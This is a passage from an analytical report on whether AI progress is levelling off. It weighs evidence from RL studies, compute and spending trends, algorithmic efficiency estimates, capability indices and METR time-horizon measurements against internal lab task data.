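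*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found this problem when comparing the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. On the straight line, returns shrink but scores keep rising, at least until they near 100%. The two fitted about equally well over the first 200 training steps. The researchers then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the same model trained on mathematics and coding levelled off and followed the S-curve more closely.

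So even the choice of practice problems can determine whether performance appears to level off. The forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

### New skills or better use of old ones

RL looks more like a new engine if it can add new ways of solving problems. If it only teaches a model to use what it learned in pre-training, the limits of pre-training may carry over. Researchers study this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds.

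A model's first attempts can get better while its score on this measure gets worse. For example, on a test with two problems, RL might make the model more reliable on one but suppress the rare approach that solves the other.

| | Success per attempt before RL | Success per attempt after RL | Solved within 1,024 attempts before RL | Solved within 1,024 attempts after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
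| Problem 2 | 0.1% | 0.01% | 64% | 10% |
| Average | 25% | 45% | 82% | 55% |

Cheng and colleagues often found this pattern in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, RL raised first-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

Even the BoxNet result doesn't show that the model learned a new approach. Cheng and colleagues proved that making rare successes more common can be enough to widen the range of problems a model solves. But their proof assumes that the model has a fixed set of strategies, so it can't show whether RL ever adds new ones.

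They also compared the strategies a model used before and after RL on 240 questions, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy absent from all 16 earlier answers to the same question. In one coding problem, all 16 earlier answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the later ones used a binary search, which repeatedly halves the search range.

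Some of these strategies were probably not new. If the original model used a strategy in 5% of its answers, a sample of 16 answers would not include it 44% of the time. Binary search was surely in the original model's training data, and RL changed how likely the model was to use it on that problem.

The distinction may not matter much to someone using the model. A model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the right attempt, while one that finds it nine times in ten is very useful. RL might also make a rare skill reliable and then build on it in later training. That could take a model far from its starting point without any single step looking like a new idea.

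### One engine or two

What happened in 2024 and 2025 supports the sceptics up to a point. Gains from pre-training had begun to disappoint, and the next big gains came from training with a different goal. On the first ARC-AGI puzzles, reasoning before answering raised scores far more than four years of larger models had. Anyone who predicted in 2023 that it would not be enough to enlarge models trained only to predict text could fairly claim to have been right about the path developers took.

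But nobody showed that the old method had reached a ceiling. Developers may have switched to RL because it was a cheaper way to improve models at the time, and Ord's figures suggest it was extremely cheap. A company that could get a large gain by adding 1% to its training bill had little reason to multiply that bill by 70.

The other view is that newer training methods still use the same engine. RL adjusts the parameters of the same transformer, building on what it learned in pre-training. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model with published methods, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, only 3.75% of its pre-training compute according to Khatri and colleagues. Their results favour this view, because performance levelled off as RL continued on the same model, and a larger model raised the limit.

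Both descriptions fit the facts, so the choice between them matters mainly for what it leads people to expect. If RL were a fully separate engine, developers could stop improving pre-training and keep making progress with RL alone, but the evidence so far suggests they will need both.

A new engine might also share some of the old one's limits. Jets flew faster than propeller planes but still needed air. Steven Byrnes's objection that a model's parameters stay fixed after training still applies to models trained with RL on checkable tasks. This kind of RL also works less well where nobody can write a reliable checker, such as for judging whether a business plan is wise.

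### Counting on the next method

Alexander argues that AGI would still not be far off if the sceptics are right that LLMs cannot reach it, even with RL. He says AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. Yann LeCun's alternative would keep deep learning and replace the LLM, so the field might need an advance about as big as the LLM itself.

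To estimate how long that might take, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for t years will probably last about as long again. His figures match the formula

chance of a successor within x years = x ÷ (t + x)

He counts nine years since the transformer and 16 since modern deep learning. The table's last column applies the same formula to the slow end of the range, which he doesn't discuss.

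| Size of advance needed | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| As big as LLMs | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the first column because it overlaps with the forecasts of people who think LLMs will be enough. He expects the real wait to be shorter than the formula suggests, since the field has far more researchers than before and AI may soon help them. Companies could also train a new kind of model at full scale quickly, because they already have the data centres.

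The first column is a good reply to the claim that needing a new method proves AGI is decades away. But by the same formula, there is a one-in-four chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as big as LLMs. The formula is also very crude. By Alexander's dates, 43 years passed between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, and modern deep learning. Someone applying the formula in 2009 would have given deep learning about a 2% chance of arriving the next year. And if AGI needs two or three such advances in a row, the wait would probably be longer.

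He also argues that companies have little reason to risk a new method while the current one still works. If scaling stalled, he says, they would spend a few months trying alternatives researchers had already proposed, and progress would resume where it had stopped. He therefore thinks that extending the current trend may be the best forecast even if LLMs have a ceiling.

A common objection to such forecasts is that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Alexander agrees that no process can grow forever but finds the objection annoying. We can know that a curve must flatten without knowing when it will, or whether another method will have taken over by then.

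The change to reasoning models fits his argument well, since OpenAI had released o1 two months before the reports about Orion. But it is only one case, and other fields have waited much longer. No successor to the jet engine has made airliners much faster. Even in AI, neural networks spent decades out of favour before deep learning took over.

There is also no reason to expect a new method to sustain the old rate of progress. If Ord is right, RL improves models much less per unit of compute than pre-training does, and it produced rapid progress only because developers started with so little of it that they could increase it many times over at little expense. The next method might have the same advantage, or it might need enormous amounts of compute from the start. A new method would not help much if progress had slowed for lack of something every method needs, such as chips or electricity.

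## Whether inputs can grow fast enough to offset shrinking returns

AI progress could stall even if scaling has no ceiling, because the next improvement might cost more than anyone will pay. The development of supersonic airliners stalled this way. Whether AI does too depends on how quickly developers can increase their compute, electricity, money and training text, and how much more they can learn to get from each.

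Under a power law, steady progress requires inputs to grow exponentially. By the re-fitted DeepMind formula, each halving of the removable part of the loss takes about 50 times as much compute as the last. A developer whose compute grows fivefold every year gets each halving in about 2.4 years. If the developer instead starts with one unit of compute and adds one more each year, the first halving takes 49 years and the second takes another 2,450.

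Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, separates the calculations that a scaling law counts, or "logical compute", from the physical resources they take:

energy used = logical compute ÷ efficiency

Efficiency here includes better chips, less precise arithmetic, model designs that skip unnecessary calculations, and software that keeps the chips busy. Suppose a developer uses the same amount of energy every year and its efficiency doubles r times a year. Lu's formula for the removable loss after t years, as a share of its starting value, is

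(1 + (2^(rt) − 1) ÷ (r ln 2))^(−γ)

where γ is the scaling exponent. The table uses the re-fitted DeepMind value of 0.178.

| Efficiency | Removable loss left after 10 years | Removable loss left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never improves | 65% | 58% |
| Doubles every two years | 45% | 24% |
| Doubles every 16 months | 35% | 14% |

The top row overstates progress because the formula adds up compute over the years. Developers usually train each larger model from scratch, so the compute they used to train smaller ones is wasted. With constant energy and efficiency, a developer who trained a new model from scratch every year would get no further along the curve. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) examines growing a trained model into a larger one, which is one way to avoid this waste.

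AI budgets have grown very fast so far. Lu concludes that AI scaling cannot continue without repeated doublings in efficiency, but that follows only if budgets stop growing.

### Compute, chips and money

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. It lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

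The recent part of this trend is uncertain because Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025. Transformer reports Epoch's finding that GPT-5 used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, which had disappointed people earlier that year. It gives two possible reasons, both temporary: companies needed time to build larger data centres, and they had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, but outsiders can't easily check whether it did.

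Most of the growth in compute has come from spending. The cost of a leading training run has grown 3.5-fold a year, while chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives roughly the fivefold annual growth in compute.

Some of the extra money went to longer training runs, but runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, and that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Developers would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5. *Slowdown After 2028* gives almost the same growth rate, a factor of 3.55 a year, for the speed of the largest training systems.

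The supply of chips is growing more slowly than that. According to Epoch, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. The leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the supply grows only by taking a larger share of it.

Inputs still have room to grow fast enough to offset shrinking returns. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share were 20% and they quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply.

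The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. One gigawatt can power roughly a million American homes, and Epoch finds that a data centre of that size can be built in about two years.

Money may run short before electricity does. Epoch expects global capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is almost 1% of world economic output, or 3% of US output, and takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

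Epoch also uses $1 trillion as a rough starting point for 2027, and sees no guarantee that spending will keep growing quickly after 2026. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, quadrupling compute each year would require spending to grow about 2.7 times a year, even with better chips. Spending would then rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of current annual US output. Epoch thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

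Investors will keep paying only if better models earn enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved as the scaling laws predicted. But demand has grown rapidly. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Even if spending stopped growing, Epoch sees no reason to expect a "wall". Companies would keep adding to their stock of chips, the chips would keep improving, and researchers could train new models with the same amount of compute.

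### The supply of text

Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch estimate that about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text exist and that developers will use them up between 2026 and 2032.

The DeepMind results can be used to estimate roughly how much compute developers could spend training on that text. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so 300 trillion is about 210 times as many. If the model's size grew in proportion, training it would take about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 50 times what Grok 4 used, or two and a half years of growth in training compute at the current rate. Developers who train smaller models on more text, to make them cheaper to run, would use up the text with less compute.

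The re-fitted formula gives a loss from limited data of about 0.01 for 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.07 for Chinchilla, so a developer would have removed most of that loss by the time the text ran out. But this estimate extrapolates the formula to 200 times as much data as Chinchilla used, and average loss may barely reflect important skills that are rare in the text.

Developers can also train on the same text several times. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* finds that when they do, running the text through the same layers repeatedly uses extra compute better than adding parameters does.

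Synthetic data, which AI models write, has a mixed record. OpenAI employees partly blamed it for Orion's disappointing results. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on model-written text, but a checker picks out the good attempts, which adds information the model didn't already have. This has worked very well in mathematics and coding.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that the possible shortages it considers would slow AI progress without stopping it. One such shortage would arise if AI needed millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect.

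### How fast efficiency is improving

In the usual version of the analogy, the propeller loses efficiency as it climbs. Returns on AI compute also shrink for any given method, but the methods keep improving, so reaching the same performance takes less compute each year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although it also includes better training data.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used hundreds of models released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how fast algorithms improved. It applied the DeepMind formula but treated each model as if it had more parameters and data than it had, by a factor that grew every year. The growth rate that best fitted the results implied that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of nearly 3 times a year.

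Later estimates range much higher. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, cite more recent work from Epoch that puts the gain at about 6 times a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it at 16 to 60 times. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the cost of running models and found a gain of about 3 times a year.

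| What the estimate measures | Period | Gain in one year | Gain in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training compute for a given performance (Ho and colleagues) | 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 9 times |
| Compute for a given performance across many tests (Epoch) | Recent models | 6 times | 36 times |
| Training compute needed to catch up with earlier models (MIRI) | 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 256 to 3,600 times |
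| Cost of running a model that gets a given score, apart from hardware and competition (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2024 to 2025 | 3 times | 9 times |

The MIRI estimate is so high partly because it includes training after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning, which improved quickly in those years. It also measures how cheaply developers can match an existing capability. They can train on a stronger model's answers, which doesn't help the developer of the strongest model. Newer models may also have seen more of the test questions, or developers may have prepared them more carefully for the tests.

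How much compute new methods appear to save also depends on the chosen level of performance. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so new methods appear to save little. But old methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard target, in which case new methods appear to account for nearly all of the improvement.

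*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three independent estimates imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. The estimates come from Ho and colleagues, *The Price of Progress*, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some estimates concern pre-training a model and others running one, and efficiency in the two could improve at different rates.

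Each estimate is also very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% range of 1.5 to 6.8 times a year for the figure based on running costs. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, different assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

### Cheaper models and a more expensive frontier

*The Price of Progress* also shows that AI can get cheaper and more expensive at the same time. The paper combines prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used to complete a test. It includes 138 prices for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only 21 for a software engineering test.

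The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year, partly because hardware got cheaper and companies competed. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can run these models, so companies can't charge much more than they cost to run. The researchers then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left the gain of about 3 times a year shown in the table.

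The cost of running the best available model on a test rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the best models became larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher spending per run. The share was smaller in mathematics and software engineering.

Falling prices weaken the claim that AI will become unaffordable, at least for what it can already do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if investment stopped growing, better chips and methods would cut the cost of a given AI task by a factor of 4 each year. A task that takes $1 billion of compute today would then cost about $250,000 in six years. The rising cost of the best models is better evidence for the sceptics, since a new capability may at first be too expensive for most potential users. Developers also have little time to earn back the cost of a model if competitors can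 soon match it for much less.

### Small models that beat larger ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker thinks the habit of scaling up is outdated. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between compute and performance has become highly uncertain, and that small models now routinely outperform much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters.

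Hooker made much the same argument in an earlier paper on regulation, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She found that a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model on a public leaderboard. She attributes this to better data and training methods, which determine how much each unit of compute improves a model.

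These comparisons are good evidence of rising efficiency but poor evidence that scaling has stopped working. The small models are newer, so they benefit from methods that the large ones lacked. The leaderboard comparison also sets the best of many small models against every large one, including badly trained ones. Testing whether size still helps would require training small and large models with the same methods.

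Parameter counts can also be misleading, because a small model trained on a lot of text may take more compute than a large one trained on little. Some of the methods Hooker credits also depend on scale. In distillation, for example, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, so somebody has to train the larger model first.

Her argument is more convincing as advice about where to look for progress. In *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Dubach quotes her as saying that less reliable gains from compute make computer scientists' work "interesting again". If better methods can make a model with 8 billion parameters outperform one with 180 billion, a company that only buys more chips is missing a large opportunity.

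### If compute grows more slowly

Effective compute is the amount of physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If physical compute grows fivefold each year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold each year and a hundredfold in about 1.7 years.

Suppose spending then stops growing and physical compute grows only 1.3 times a year, roughly the rate at which chips have historically become more cost-effective. If efficiency still grows 3 times a year, effective compute grows 3.9 times a year. A hundredfold increase then takes about 3.4 years, so progress takes twice as long but does not level off.

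This assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate without the growth in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that it might not. The researchers started with a small transformer and undid recent improvements one at a time. Most of these had each cut compute by less than half. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

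The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching one level of loss, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. They estimated that by 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers had cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that better proportions of parameters and data, as in Chinchilla, had cut it by another factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, the total reduction was a factor of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose benefits grow with compute accounted for 88% of that reduction.

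Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new invention. When compute grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 63% a year just because the models are larger. If compute grew by a factor of only 1.3 a year, the advantage would grow about 10% a year, and if compute stopped growing, the advantage would too. A developer who already uses transformers gains nothing new from this advantage, because the transformer's own scaling curve already includes it.

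The last row of the table shows what could happen if 88% of today's efficiency growth also depends on compute, and that share slows in proportion to the growth of compute on a logarithmic scale.

| Growth of physical compute per year | Growth of efficiency per year | Time for effective compute to grow 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 1.7 years |
| 1.3 times | 3 times | 3.4 years |
| 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 8.3 years |

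Progress would then be about five times slower than it is now, which many people would call a plateau.

But the 88% is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated to models that used vastly more compute. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the result considerably, and better settings might have made the LSTMs look more efficient. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

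Better data might account for more of the progress than Gundlach and colleagues allow. They estimated its contribution at no more than threefold and left it out of their total. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared improvements in models from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 with improvements in public training data over a similar period. They say a naive reading of their results is that most progress between 2019 and 2024 came from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion, but argues that changes to the algorithms had begun to matter more. Developers can choose better text without using more compute, so gains from data might continue even if growth in compute slows. But filtering the same web pages can probably only improve models so much.

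For anyone who can keep scaling, methods whose benefits grow with compute also make returns shrink less steeply, because the loss falls faster as compute increases. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* cites evidence that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, have benefits that grow this way. Gundlach and colleagues instead assumed a constant twofold saving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that forecasters can't treat better methods and more compute as interchangeable if the methods work better at larger scales.

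A shortage of compute could also slow the search for better methods, since researchers have to test their ideas. An improvement that matters only in large models may look useless in a small experiment. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers this objection with a standard economic formula for combining labour and equipment. In one simple version,

research output = 2 × L × K ÷ (L + K)

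where L is the amount of research labour and K is the compute available for experiments. If both are 1, output is 1. If K stays at 1, output can never exceed 2, even with an unlimited number of human or AI researchers. This is a ceiling on how fast research can go, and the improvements it produces would still add up from year to year.

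## What measured progress can show about a plateau

If AI were nearing a ceiling or running short of something it needed, measurements of its abilities should eventually show progress slowing. The slowdown may show up late, because a curve that will level off can look much like one that won't until it is about halfway to its limit.

### When a ceiling becomes visible

The usual model of growth with a limit is the logistic curve, an S-curve with the formula

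capability = K ÷ (1 + e^(−rt))

K is the limit, r is the early growth rate, and t is time, counted from the moment when capability reaches half its limit. Long before that moment, the curve is almost identical to the exponential K × e^(rt). Dividing one by the other shows how far the logistic curve has fallen behind:

logistic ÷ exponential = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(rt)) = 1 − capability ÷ K

The shortfall therefore equals the share of the limit already reached. The table shows what this means for an ability that at first doubles every four months.

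| Share of the limit reached | Shortfall below the exponential | Time left until the midpoint | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 27 months | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 10% | 13 months | 4.4 months |
| 25% | 25% | 6 months | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 50% | none | 8.0 months |

Measurements of AI are rarely precise enough to detect the smaller shortfalls. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would take. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5's horizon at a 50% success rate to be 214 minutes, with a confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes.

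Suppose the exponential trend predicted 214 minutes, but progress was already halfway to a ceiling and the model's true horizon was only 107 minutes. An interval of the same proportions would run from 59 to 240 minutes, which still includes 214. With an interval this wide, a measurement of a single model could not rule out the exponential trend until progress was about 55% of the way to the ceiling.

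Several models give a clearer picture than one, and comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the individual horizons. But all the models attempt the same tasks, so a mistake about how long those tasks take people affects every result. A ceiling would become obvious soon after the midpoint, because four months past it the exponential in this example would predict three times the true value.

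### Scores that cannot pass 100%

Test scores have the opposite problem, because they flatten even if ability doesn't. Shukla based his claim of a scaling wall on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. He fitted an S-curve of accuracy against compute, anchored it to two models, and found that it levels off near 95%. He took 90% as a rough stand-in for AGI.

Two models are too few to determine where a curve levels off, so the estimated limit depends heavily on assumptions, one of which is probably a mistake. Shukla used 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in the DeepMind formula that is the exponent for parameters. The original constants give 0.155 for compute. Ten times the compute removes 54% of the removable loss with an exponent of 0.34, compared with 30% at 0.155, so his curve flattens too early.

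His stand-in for AGI is also hard to accept. On his curve, a model reaches 90% with about 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. By Ord's figures, GPT-4 used twice as much, and it was clearly not AGI.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the 100% limit by combining many tests. It uses a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. In the version that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets out for a similar index of mathematics, the chance of a right answer is

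1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

where a is how sharply a question separates strong models from weak ones. The table applies this to two imaginary tests with difficulties of 130 and 160, both with an a of 0.15.

| Model's ability | Score on the easier test | Score on the harder test |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 82% | 5% |
| 150 | 95% | 18% |
| 160 | 99% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 82% |

Judged by the easier test alone, progress would appear to almost stop after 150. The index keeps rising at the same rate as long as people keep writing harder tests.

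Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, o1 about 142 in December 2024, and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. The best score rose by about 9 points a year between GPT-4 and o1, and by about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. Epoch's own fits show the best score rising by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate, and by 14 a year from September 2024 to September 2026.

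These figures show no plateau, but a point on the index is not a fixed amount of intelligence. Steady growth means that models keep passing harder tests at a steady rate. It can't show how much more useful each step makes them.

Epoch AI also looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early results and compared how well they predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and earlier models best described the other three measures, and reasoning models improved two to three times as fast.

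WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers may not have trained their models for. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. None of the eight curves levels off towards a limit, so the study could show that progress had sped up but did not test whether progress was approaching a ceiling.

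Progress may have sped up again since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used the company's internal data, including results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR estimated about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but was very unsure of that figure.

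Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period used for comparison. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace.

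### METR's time horizons

METR's version 1.1, which it released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times skilled people on many of the tasks and estimates the rest. It then fits a curve to each model's results that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and models usually finish much faster than people.

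A horizon has no upper limit, so unlike a test score it doesn't have to flatten. How fast it has grown depends on the period and the tasks:

| Results used | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, partly from the older set of tasks | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, version 1.1 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024, version 1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update, with longer tasks | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

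The data also contain something close to a real plateau, when OpenAI's main models hardly improved on this measure for more than a year. METR's later estimates give a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the GPT-4 of March 2023, 3.6 minutes for the version released that November, and about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then reached 60 minutes in February 2025, about twelve times as long as GPT-4o. A forecast that extended the earlier, nearly flat trend would have missed this increase.

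The measurements became less reliable as models improved. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting that had made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for the strongest models, including GPT-5, were probably somewhat too high.

METR's (2026) post on the correction also describes how much Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of just under 12 hours depended on other choices. Without the publicly available tasks, it fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the model had made no mistakes on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. It fell to 9 hours, even though this hypothetical model was strictly better. The real model's few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

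The test was also running out of tasks that the strongest models couldn't do. Version 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. No task was longer than 30 hours. The longest estimates are probably too high on average, because the most extreme values in a set of noisy estimates tend to be exaggerated. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results above 16 hours were unreliable. A plateau or a sudden leap after that point could have come from the tasks rather than the models.

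On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relaying a report in The Information, wrote in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of tasks that models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days.

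That is slower than the 89 days METR reported in January. If progress follows a logistic curve, a doubling time that lengthens from 89 to 110 days means progress has reached about 19% of its limit, which would put the ceiling at tasks of about five work weeks. But METR's original tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024, and switching to version 1.1 alone changed it to 89. The apparent slowdown is about the same size as the effect of changing the tasks, so it isn't good evidence of a ceiling.

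The update also isn't good evidence that any ceiling is far away. At the current pace, horizons would reach five work weeks in about eight months.

### Slower progress in real work

Time horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. Under METR's formula, the 80% horizon is

h × (1 ÷ 4)^(1 ÷ β)

Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is a little over an hour, about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the model had made errors at the same constant rate throughout every task, its 80% horizon would have been about a third of its 50% horizon, or nearly four hours. The larger gap suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

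The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons limits what people can safely hand over to a model, but it isn't evidence of slowing unless it widens. METR finds that the two horizons have grown at similar rates. The 80% figures are also less certain, because METR reads them off the same two-parameter curve as the 50% figures instead of measuring them separately. Other reasonable curves would raise the 80% figures by up to 100%.

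The strongest evidence of slower progress comes from work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published on how often AI completes their researchers' tasks. He found that models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after he adjusted for unclear tasks and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extending METR's trend with ECI scores gives task lengths 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's at the same success rate.

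Part of this difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's own researchers may do similar work up to ten times faster. Real tasks also come with vague instructions and no automatic checker.

Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports success rates for two ranges of task length. METR's formula can convert these rates into rough horizons, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of each range.

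| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, but the 80% horizon hardly moved. The same data can therefore support either side, depending on how reliable they think AI has to be.

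The 80% estimates are the weaker of the two because they extend a curve fitted to tasks of several hours down to 15-minute tasks. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, the figures are consistent with Naam's claim that models' reliability on real work is improving much more slowly than their best results.

Results also differ a great deal by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. That shows researchers find the agents valuable, but heavy use can coexist with modest results.

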